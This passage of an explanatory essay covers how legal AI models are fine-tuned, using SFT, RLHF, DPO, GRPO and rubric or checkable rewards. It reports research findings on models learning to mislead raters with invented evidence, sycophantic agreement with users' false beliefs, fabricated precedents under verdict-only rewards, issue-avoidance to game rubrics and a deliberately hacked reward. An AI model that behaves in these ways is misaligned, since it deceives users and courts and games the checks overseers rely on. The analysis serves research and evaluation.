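In October 2026, general models had the three highest scores on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Two were Claude models and one was a Gemini model, and all scored above 88%. Vals AI's newer *Legal Research Bench*, which covers research questions in US law, seems to show a legal model scoring below its general counterpart. On 5 November 2026, it listed GLM Legal at 41.83% and the general GLM 5.3 at 49.04%. These all-pass rates are the share of answers that meet every required criterion.

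GLM Legal should be compared with its base model rather than with GLM 5.3. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-Legal Z.ai*, the Chinese developer Z.ai built it on GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper model that scored 45.19%. The published percentages fit a test of 208 questions, which would put the gap between GLM Legal and Flash at seven questions. That is too few to show that legal training did any harm. GLM Legal also processed less than a third as much text per question as Flash, so part of the gap may come from shorter searches.

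We can learn even less about SFT from this result, because none of the three training stages Blanco describes is SFT: further training on legal texts, reinforcement learning in tens of thousands of simulated legal tasks, and a cycle that turns lawyers' assessments of the output into a training signal. On another benchmark, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), this training raised the all-pass rate from 6.7% to 19.2%. LAB has more than 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, according to Applied Compute, and each task comes with source documents. These tasks are close to the ones used to train GLM Legal, which probably explains why the model improved on LAB and not on open-ended research.

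Harvey, a legal AI company, got a similar result when it and Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train GLM-5.1, an older general model, on such tasks. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* reports that the model's all-pass rate on LAB rose from 5.9% to 12.6%. Much of the improvement came from better working habits, such as always producing the requested document and not rounding 1.9 to 2. The general model Claude Opus 4.8 still had a higher all-pass rate. So in 2026 specialised training makes a given model better at the kind of work it was trained on, but a court shouldn't assume that a product labelled "legal" has more legal knowledge than the best general model.

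### Why imitation copies disparities

A court that fine-tunes a model on its own judgments gets the court's habits along with its style. This follows from the training objective. Suppose that judges allowed a late claim in a share *q* of past cases with a certain description, and that the model gives probability *p* to the word "allowed" and 1 − *p* to "refused". The average contribution of that word to the sum is

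q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is largest when *p* equals *q*. If judges allowed 60% of late claims from people with lawyers and 40% of otherwise identical claims from people without, training pushes the model towards 0.6 and 0.4. Software that always picks the more probable word would then be less equal than the judges, because it would recommend allowing every claim in the first group and none in the second.

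Imitation can also remove some unfairness. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) describes a study of Israeli parole boards in which favourable rulings fell from about 65% just after a food break to nearly zero before the next one. Other researchers have disputed that hunger was the cause. Case files don't record when the judge last ate, so a model trained on those rulings would average over the whole day and treat prisoners with identical files alike. It could still learn biases based on sex, ethnicity or wealth, because files often reveal them.

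In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details change the prison term a model gives. They started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 factors that should not affect the outcome, including the defendant's sex, ethnicity and education, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. These factors had 161 possible values in total. For each value, the researchers changed only the relevant sentence in the case file, which gave 177,100 versions. They dropped cases where Chinese law makes the changed factor relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They gave the versions to 16 models and compared the prison terms for different versions of the same case, using a regression to separate consistent shifts from random variation.

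Hu and colleagues found bias across the models, more pronounced for personal characteristics such as sex and ethnicity than for other factors. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to be more biased, as one would expect if the real sentences contain disparities that an accurate model reproduces. This is a correlation, and the study did not test whether fine-tuning models on judgments increases their bias. Still, a court that selects a sentencing tool by how well it predicts past sentences may be selecting for bias.

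Models can show human biases more weakly or more strongly than people do. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found a weaker halo effect in models, so irrelevant advantages such as high socioeconomic status influenced their judgments less. But the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to see someone as morally better because they have been wronged. A court would have to measure both effects in the system it plans to use, since results for human judges won't predict either.

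### Who chooses the examples

Developers don't have to train on raw judgments. Experienced judges could write the example answers, or editors could remove the bad ones. SFT doesn't need an enormous number of examples, and Becker and colleagues used only 3,468. Editors could also include each file twice, changing only the claimant's sex and keeping the answer the same, which would push the two probabilities closer together. A court should prefer these methods to training on its unedited archive, although the paired files only protect against bias based on characteristics the editors thought to vary.

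They also move the decision to whoever writes and selects the examples. For *Unilaw-R1*, other models largely did this work. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 scored it for legal soundness and rewrote some of it. Where several lines of reasoning were valid, the pipeline favoured those closer to recognised legal standards and practices, so one model's assessment of those standards helped determine which arguments another would learn. This may be tolerable for exam questions, which have an answer key, but there is none for a borderline claim under section 33. Two careful judges could write opposite example answers for the same file, and whichever answer the developer keeps would influence the draft in every similar case.

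A court could at least publish its examples and name who wrote them, so that lawyers could criticise them. When two answers to the same question differ, it could also keep both and ask a wider group of judges which is better. Preference training relies on such comparisons, but SFT cannot use them because it only raises the probability of the answer it is given.

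## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: learning from preferences

Suppose a model writes two answers to the clerk's question about the children's home. According to answer A, the sexual abuse allegation is in time, but the beating allegation is decades late and can proceed only if the judge allows it under section 33. According to answer B, the whole claim is in time because Parliament abolished the limit. B is shorter and more confident, but wrong about the beating. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between answers like these, so whether it makes answers like B more or less likely depends on which answer people prefer.

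### From choices to a trained model

Developers usually start with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They sample several answers to each request and ask people which they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

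Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model's weights to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made.

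Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A high score means that people would probably choose the answer over the alternatives, all of which may be bad law. The formula also hides disagreement between groups. Suppose 60% of the raters are lay users, who choose answer B over answer A 80% of the time, and the other 40% are lawyers, who choose B 5% of the time. B then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50% of the comparisons. The reward model gives A and B the same score, although neither group thinks they are equally good.

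In the last step, the developer trains the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The starting model is π₀ and the model in training is π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers *y* that π gives to a request *x*, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point. Without it, the model tends to learn to produce strange text that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

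The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the starting model writes B 20% of the time, and the raters liked B enough to give it a reward 1 higher than A's. With β = 1, training raises B's share to 40%. With β = 0.5 the share is 65%, and with β = 0.25 it is 93%. A large penalty β limits the harm from bad preferences and the benefit from good ones equally.

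### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from the choices to the trained model in one step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. If the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward can also be worked out from the ideal model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that is the same for every answer to x

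Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the last term cancel, because A and B answer the same request. What remains is a predicted preference that depends only on the two language models:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)))))

The developer trains the language model directly to make the recorded choices probable under this formula. For example, if training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference between the logarithms is log 4. With β = 0.5, the formula then predicts that 67% of people prefer A. If more than 67% did, further training would widen the difference.

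DPO is simpler than the full pipeline and takes less compute, since it needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate new answers during training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes both methods as preference fine-tuning, and people often call both RLHF. Both fit whatever preferences the raters expressed, which is a weakness for a court, so the selection of raters matters more than the choice between the methods.

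### Who should choose?

Lay users can tell whether an answer is clear, addresses their question and gets their own story right. The man suing over the children's home would notice if the answer gave the wrong decade, but probably not that B misstates the new section, and B tells him what he hopes to hear. Any product that asks users to rate its answers collects preferences of this kind. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings encourage agreement most when users rate answers to their own questions, because a rater with a mistaken belief may favour the answer that shares it, but they have not tested this.

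A lawyer who knows the area would reject B at once, and might also see that A leaves out a useful argument. But a lawyer in a hurry may not open the cited cases, and can then easily miss that a real case is cited for something it did not decide. Lawyers who grade the same answers also disagree. Some of that disagreement may come from their work, since a lawyer who usually acts for insurers and one who acts for claimants may find different answers helpful.

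Judges are better placed to say whether a note is balanced and would help them decide. But a judge can't tell from the note alone that it omits a police statement on page 400 of the record. A judge who is sceptical of late claims may also prefer notes that recommend refusing them. If a ministry chose the judges who rate the notes, it would have a new way to influence outcomes without changing the law.

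Appeal courts have the most information, because they hear both sides and have a reasoned decision to review. In Mrs Richardson's case, the Court of Appeal took account of the children's claim, whereas a rater comparing two drafts that both left it out would have had no reason to think of it. But appeal courts see only the cases that someone can afford to appeal. They also tend to uphold a discretionary decision unless the judge made an error of principle, even if they would have decided differently themselves. And they can be wrong for a long time. Until June 2006, training on preferences drawn from English appeal courts would have rewarded answers that followed *Walkley*.

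A sensible developer would ask these groups different questions. Lay users could rate clarity, lawyers could rate legal accuracy against the sources, and judges could rate balance against the record. Keeping the scores separate would also prevent the false tie between A and B in the earlier calculation.

### When the persuasive answer is wrong

Human raters reward answers that persuade them, and legal errors are often persuasive, so RLHF can reward errors that are stated confidently.

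The first premise has good experimental support, though from outside law. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them and a bonus for judging correctly. After RLHF, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one version, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF. The model had learned to select or invent misleading evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

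Giving raters more time may not be enough. In that version, the reward model was trained on judgments from evaluators who had no time limit, and it still produced a more misleading model. The people who judged the final answers did have a time limit, so the study doesn't show that a lawyer with hours to check an answer would be fooled as often.

The second premise needs some care. Many legal errors are crude, such as invented cases, but raters who catch only those will give good marks to answers with subtle errors, which then stay in the training data. Answer B makes much the same mistake as counsel's argument in *KHX*. The judge had to work through the wording of the new section to reject that argument, and few raters will do that for every pair of answers.

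Shapira and colleagues tested how raters' bias affects a model's behaviour by studying sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. They took general-knowledge questions and added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed had a higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where agreeing scored higher, and rarer on questions where correcting the belief did.

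The argument is right that RLHF can reward confident error, but on most of these questions the reward models scored the true answer higher. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. In the earlier example, with β = 1, a reward gap of 1 raised B's share from 20% to 40%. If the starting model had written B only 1% of the time, the same gap would have raised that share to 2.7%. RLHF should therefore do most harm where a model is already unsure, which in law probably means recent reforms and areas with few decided cases.

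Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common, which is exactly 1 in the A and B example with β = 1. Knowing when to apply the penalty is difficult because users often imply a belief without stating it, so software that detects agreement will make mistakes. In legal work the developer must also know that the belief is false, but a claimant's view of section 33 may be merely arguable.

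### Sycophancy in legal work

Models often agree with users on questions outside law. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which simple statements of opinion led models from seven families to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average.

It can take a less obvious form in law. For *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had legal experts turn 461 Chinese and American cases into two accounts, one of what the client believed and the other of what the court found. A language model played the client, and each of 26 other models acted as the lawyer, interviewing the client for up to ten turns and then writing a memo. GPT-5.5 came first, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for covering the relevant facts but only 0.58 for treating them as the court record required, for instance by noting that a belief was unproved.

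Claude Opus 4.6's memo on a performance pay dispute covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in it. But the model adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus. The memo scored zero on the legal issues. A client might well have given it the highest rating, and a reward model fitted to such ratings would have rewarded similar memos.

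DLawBench did not test whether RLHF caused these failures, and some of them may be due to poor interviewing. The models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk than with clients who challenged them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly gave way under pressure. This matters for courts because people without lawyers are often both deferential and reluctant to talk.

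A model can also slant its work when nobody has expressed an opinion. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes the risk that a model told to act for one side will leave out relevant information that hurts that side. Advocates may properly choose what to emphasize, but a judge who is given the resulting summary as neutral has been misled. Documents can also sway a model, much as a user's opinion can. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-OSS 120B answered 92.5% of questions about EU law correctly with genuine documents and 13.4% with subtly altered ones.

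### Replacing taste with expert rubrics

A developer can have experts list what a good answer must contain, rather than asking people which answer they prefer. This makes graders less likely to reward a persuasive but incorrect answer, because a criterion such as "checks whether the contract provides for the bonus" leaves little room for style to influence the score. AI graders can apply such criteria fairly well. In DLawBench, a panel of models using the experts' criteria agreed with legal experts on 95.5% of 422 items, though this doesn't show that the list of criteria is complete.

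Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, built a whole training method for Chinese law on this idea. With help from legal experts, they divided the quality of an answer into three dimensions:

- *Style* covers wording and sentence structure. Software compares the answer's legal terms, emotive words, sentence lengths and common phrases with those in 1,000 real judgments.
- *Element* covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. An AI judge scores each from 0 to 1.
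- *Chain* covers the reasoning, including whether the steps are in order, complete, correct and free of repetition. Fixed rules score it if the task prescribes the steps, and an AI judge does so otherwise.

The preference pairs came from five models' answers to each question, scored on one dimension at a time. Each pair matched the best answer with a close rival, a good answer with a middling one, or a middling answer with a much worse one. The pairs were then used for DPO and to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model for each dimension. No person chose between the answers, so the human contribution is in the criteria.

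The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small general model. The fixed-rule reward depended on the final answer for element and chain, and on word overlap with a reference text for style.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element (out of 100) | Chain (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| SFT | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning with a fixed-rule reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
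| SFT, then reinforcement learning with the reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

DPO improved on the untrained model in every dimension, but SFT on the highest-scoring answers improved it more. Reinforcement learning with the reward model scored highest, though it had the advantage of starting from the SFT model, whereas DPO started from the untrained one. Reinforcement learning gained six points over SFT on element but only 0.4 on chain, so it was much better at getting the right components into an answer than at improving the reasoning between them.

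The element score could favour a detailed false citation over a vague reference to the right law, which should make a court uneasy. The AI judge's instructions give the most credit for a statute when the answer supplies the law's name, the article number and the content of the rule. They also tell it to penalise fabrication, but it receives only the question and the answer, so it can recognise a fabricated article only from what it learned in training. Giving it access to verified statutes would address this problem. The style reward has a similar weakness, since it makes an answer resemble a judgment whether or not the law in it is correct.

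Training can go badly wrong when the reward measures too little of the task, as *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) shows. The study trained Llama-2-7B to predict whether the Supreme Court of India would accept or reject an appeal, and to explain why. After SFT on about 12,000 cases, it used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one, as judged by a smaller AI model. The paper discusses human feedback at length, but the study collected no human preferences.

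The model's explanations got worse after reinforcement learning. Their score for word overlap with legal annotators' explanations fell from 0.50 after SFT to 0.19, and in a second comparison from 0.42 to 0.30. The model also invented precedents and legal principles, and in one example wrongly stated that the court had upheld a right to privacy. The reward depended only on the verdict, so it did not discourage fabricated reasons for a correct prediction.

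Nigam and colleagues' result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because they used an old model, a short training run and about $100 of computing, and because word overlap is a poor measure of legal quality. LexReward's gains are evidence for reinforcement learning. The Nigam result is better evidence that if a court wants a model to give sound reasons, the training has to reward those reasons.

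### Court opinions as a source of rewards

Courts have published millions of judgments about who behaved properly, and *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) proposes using them as reward data. Each example would consist of a situation, an action, and a reward that depends on whether the court approved of the action. The paper's test case was fiduciary duty, the duty of someone such as a trustee to act in another person's interests. In one example, a bank left its employees in more expensive funds even though its pension plan could have bargained for cheaper ones, so the reward is negative.

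Nay began with more than 18,000 American opinions from 2018 to 2022 and used a language model to extract the examples. After he removed the less relevant opinions, just over 500 remained. The best model he tested predicted the reward correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. He proposed reinforcement learning on such data but did not carry it out.

The proposal is attractive because a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and answers to a higher court, unlike a user giving thumbs-up feedback. But extracting the data requires care. In three of the six examples from the pension case, the description of the situation begins with what the claimants *alleged*. Courts often assume that allegations are true when they decide whether a case may proceed, so a negative reward might record an accusation not yet proved. Nay planned to have paralegals check the data.

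A deeper objection is that litigated cases are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 1,000 trustees make the same kind of investment, and 980 of them act properly and face no complaints. The other 20 face claims. In 16 of these, the answer is obvious and the parties settle. Courts decide the remaining four and find a breach in two. A model trained on the opinions would see a breach in half the cases, although at most 2% of the trustees did anything wrong. The outcomes in Nay's data were also split about evenly.

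Court opinions don't record everything that separates the cases courts decide from the ones that settle, since people also settle because they run out of money or a witness refuses to testify. This weakens an otherwise fair defense of training reward models on opinions. The defense is that a reward model needs the right label for each set of facts, not the overall rate of wrongdoing, and that close cases are the most informative because they show where the boundary lies.

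The objection matters more for a tool that advises people whether to sue than for one that helps judges with contested cases, because the cases judges handle are mostly the kind that produce opinions and the cases people seek advice on mostly are not. For late claims under section 33, published judgments largely involve claimants whose lawyers thought the case worth fighting. Rewards based on those judgments would provide little information about people who ask a chatbot whether they are too late and who may never see a lawyer.

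## Training on rewards that can be checked

A checkable reward is a training score that comes from comparing an answer with a known result or a rule. Software can score some legal answers this way without human judgment. For example, the injured cyclist in Leeds had until 3 March 2025 to sue, and a program can compare that date with the one in a model's answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the software extracts the final answer and gives it 1 if it matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

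Reward models fitted to preferences, by contrast, can respond to an answer's length, its formatting and its agreement with the user, according to research cited in *HARVE* (2026). None of these affects whether two dates match. But the program checks only the date, so it gives a score of 1 to an answer that reaches 3 March 2025 by relying on an invented case, and 0 to one that explains the law perfectly but miscounts by a day.

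### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method of training on such scores. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the software scores them all. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of answer *i*, r̄ is the group's mean score and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model answers the cyclist's question four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and fourth answers more likely and the other two less likely. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Some older methods use a second model to estimate the expected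 score, but GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory.

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other answers are correct. If only the first of the four answers is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four have the same score, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Ties are common with rubrics. When Cai and colleagues built LexReward, they found that rubrics often gave identical scores to answers of different quality, which is one reason they trained reward models on the rubric scores.

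The basic method assigns an answer's advantage to every word in that answer. If the fourth answer cited an invented case before giving the right date, training would also make that citation more probable, unless the wrong answers cited it just as often.

Dividing by *s* also inflates small differences. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. This can't happen when a program marks answers only right or wrong, but it can when a model judge gives fractions of a point for style. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. Without it, the advantages would be ±0.005 for the nearly equal scores and ±0.5 for the others.

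### What software can check in a legal answer

The text of a statute is the easiest thing to check. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for Chinese law that equals the share of an answer's statute citations that are genuine. Software extracts the name, article number and wording of each cited statute, then finds the real provision with the closest wording. The citation counts as genuine only if the quoted words appear in that provision and the name and number match.

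A program can similarly look up whether a cited case exists, but the lookup doesn't show whether the case supports the point. The database also has to be current. With a database from May 2026, training would reward answers that apply the old three-year limit to the sexual abuse claim against the children's home.

Checking an answer's citations against those in the court's judgment is less reliable, because several cases may establish the same point. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, found at least 25 Korean Supreme Court case numbers associated with a single rule about debtors who give away their property. Each judgment that applied the rule cited only one or two of them, so this check would have marked many good citations as wrong. The researchers left citation accuracy out of their score.

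Software can also check whether a model predicts what a past court decided, but the court may have been wrong. A dataset compiled in the spring of 2006 would have recorded the ruling against Mrs Richardson as correct, although the Court of Appeal later reversed it.

Rewarding a model for matching past outcomes can also widen disparities more than imitation does. In the earlier example, judges allowed 60% of late claims from people with lawyers and 40% of those from people without, and SFT pushed the model towards the same percentages. If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a model that allows a share *p* of the claims in the first group earns on average

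0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is largest when *p* is 1. In the second group, the best share is 0. The reward therefore pushes the model towards allowing every claim from people with lawyers and refusing every claim from people without, and only the penalty for drifting holds it back.

No program can directly check the quality of legal reasoning, so developers have to score it with a rubric, another model or both. This brings back some of the subjective judgment that checkable rewards were supposed to remove.

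### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

Unilaw-R1, the small Chinese model trained mostly on multiple-choice questions, had a reward with three parts:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. For legal validity, another language model reads the reasoning and scores it 0, 1 or 2, based on how well it matches the reference answer and follows instructions about legal syllogisms and citations. A right answer can earn 1.0 even if its reasoning scores 0, while a wrong answer whose reasoning scores 2 earns 0.3. Putting the right answer above good reasoning is sensible for an exam, but guessing on a four-option question with one right answer will succeed a quarter of the time.

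The model-based verifier has more influence than you would expect from its weight of 0.1. Suppose all four answers in a group are right and correctly formatted, with validity scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2. Their rewards are 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. So on questions that the model always answers correctly and in the right format, only the verifier's scores guide training.

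Cai and colleagues report averages over three Chinese legal benchmarks, one of which they made. The original model scored 46.6%, SFT alone raised this to 48.0%, reinforcement learning alone to 50.4%, and the two together to 53.2%. In a separate comparison, adding the validity reward made training faster and the answers more accurate. The verifier was meant to judge the model's reasoning, but the researchers did not evaluate the reasoning steps, so their results don't show whether the verifier improved them.

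Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, reward reasoning without asking a judge for an opinion. They measure how much the reasoning raises the model's confidence in its answer, which they call information gain. Leaving aside a separate reward for format, the formula is

reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

Here ΔQ is the average raw score (logit) that the model gives the words of the answer after reasoning, minus the score it gives them without reasoning. The function σ, also used in the Bradley-Terry formula, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, it is 0.5 if the reasoning made no difference, 0.73 if the reasoning raised the score by 5, and 0.27 if it lowered the score by 5.

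This resembles the earlier test of whether a recommendation depends on the reason given for it. If the model would have recommended the same thing without the reasoning, the reasoning receives little reward. But confidence is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound. An invented precedent that directly supports the right answer could raise confidence more than an accurate account of a mixed line of cases, and the formula would then give the invented precedent the higher reward.

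A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.45 on five tasks in Chinese law, compared with 70.48 when Dai and colleagues left out the information gain. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from predicting prison sentences, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 67.1%. The model did slightly worse at calculating sums of money. A court should be wary of a gain concentrated in sentencing, because the answers treated as correct there are past sentences.

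### Issue trees from court judgments

Lee and colleagues built LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 Korean court judgments, and drew its rubrics from those judgments. A language model extracted a tree of issues from each judgment, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each issue. In one case, a family sued an insurer over a death. The demand for payment is at the top of the tree. Below it is the question of whether the policy covered the death, and below that are the questions of whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external.

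An answer can earn up to 10 points: 5 for predicting the court's final order correctly, up to 2 for covering the issues in the tree, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Each issue below the top one carries an equal share of the points for coverage and for conclusions. If there are four such issues, an answer that predicts the right order, discusses three issues and gets two of them right earns 5 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 8 points. A correct order with no analysis earns 5, as does a flawless analysis that ends in the wrong order. Other weights would be defensible, and a court that cared more about reasons could give more points for the analysis.

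Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and tested it on 300 cases. Its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77 when the reward was the full LEGIT score, and to 4.31 when the reward depended only on the final order. The much larger Gemma-3-27B scored 4.82 without this training, and GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models in the study, scored 5.71.

Part of this gap is expected, because the first model trained on the same score that the test used. But it also predicted the final order better than the model trained only on that order. This may be partly because GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of answers in a group. When every answer gets the order wrong, a reward based only on the order scores them all the same and the model learns nothing, but the rubric can still give better attempts higher scores. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so the size of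 the gap is uncertain.

After training, the model discussed fewer of the issues. It earned more points by reaching the right conclusions, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to a wrong final order. This is a problem in a judge's assistant, because judges most need help with points that are easy to miss. Mrs Richardson's appeal, for example, depended partly on a consideration that counsel had overlooked. Giving coverage more than 2 of the 10 points might reduce the problem, but it might also lead the model to list every issue it can find.

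The scores also depend on model judges. Two groups of Korean lawyers applied the rubrics to 44 answers, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the lawyers and the stronger commercial models was lower, between 0.62 and 0.74. The model that graded the final test was more lenient than the lawyers and sometimes accepted a similar but incorrect legal concept. Using different models as judges in training and testing was a good precaution, but the lawyers had graded answers from off-the-shelf models, so they did not confirm the improvement from 4.02 to 4.77.

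LEGIT contains no cases in which the judge had discretion over the order. Lee and colleagues excluded criminal cases and removed any judgment that mentioned compensation for damages, shares of fault or payment for pain and suffering. Decisions under section 33 would be excluded for the same reason, so LEGIT's results don't show how well this training would work for them.

### Law written as code

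In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose replacing the model judge with a program that checks legal rules mathematically. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language, and a small verifier, independent of the model, would check the translation. They build on Catala, a programming language for law that, like statutes, states a general rule and then lists exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict. If none applies and the general rule's condition is met, it returns the general rule's result.

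German deadlines are a good candidate. If an event on 31 January 2026 starts a one-month period, the day of the event doesn't count and the period would end on 31 February. That date doesn't exist, so the law moves the end to 28 February. This is a Saturday, so the deadline moves again, to Monday 2 March. The verifier could prove that no input gives a deadline earlier than the event that triggered it.

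During training, the model would write several translations of each statute, and the verifier would score each one. A translation would get full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests taken from legal commentaries and worked examples, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests, and nothing if it is not well formed. GRPO would then train the model towards the higher-scoring translations.

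*Closing the Loop* is only a design. Heydari and Leowald trained no model and say they have not benchmarked the system. They cite an encouraging study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of its code was syntactically valid, though syntactically valid code can still state the wrong rule. There is stronger evidence that formal code is useful, since writing the rules for family benefits in Catala exposed an error in the software a French agency used to calculate them.

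The paper calls a reward from such a verifier "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because the verifier never rewards something it cannot certify. That claim is too strong, since a program can be internally consistent, pass every test and still encode the wrong law. To translate the June 2026 reform into a program, someone would have to decide whether the exception for sexual abuse covers a beating alleged in the same claim, which the parties in *KHX* disagreed about. If no test involved a mixed claim, the verifier would accept either reading.

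Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this problem, which they call the specification gap. They propose to narrow it by automatically generating large numbers of test cases and printing the code beside the statute so that lawyers can compare them. Both would help, but a lawyer still has to say what the right result is in each difficult case.

For words such as "equitable", the verifier could check only that a draft addresses each factor listed in section 33, not that it weighs them sensibly. The design is therefore most promising for deadlines, benefits and taxes, where no judge has to weigh factors and an arithmetic mistake can make someone lose a claim.

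### A reward that was bad on purpose

Reward hacking means raising the training score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *Multi-Reward Hacking* repeats a formal definition, under which a training reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if one version of a model can earn more of the training reward on average than another version, but less of the true reward.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, set out to produce an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on 476 yes-or-no questions from 16 LegalBench tasks, on subjects such as hearsay and personal jurisdiction. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored whether the answer was right and whether it was there at all:

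reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

Sahoo and Shenk measured each quantity in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at three in either direction. They used GRPO with groups of eight answers, then tested the model on 320 other questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
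| Correct, among answers in that format | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |

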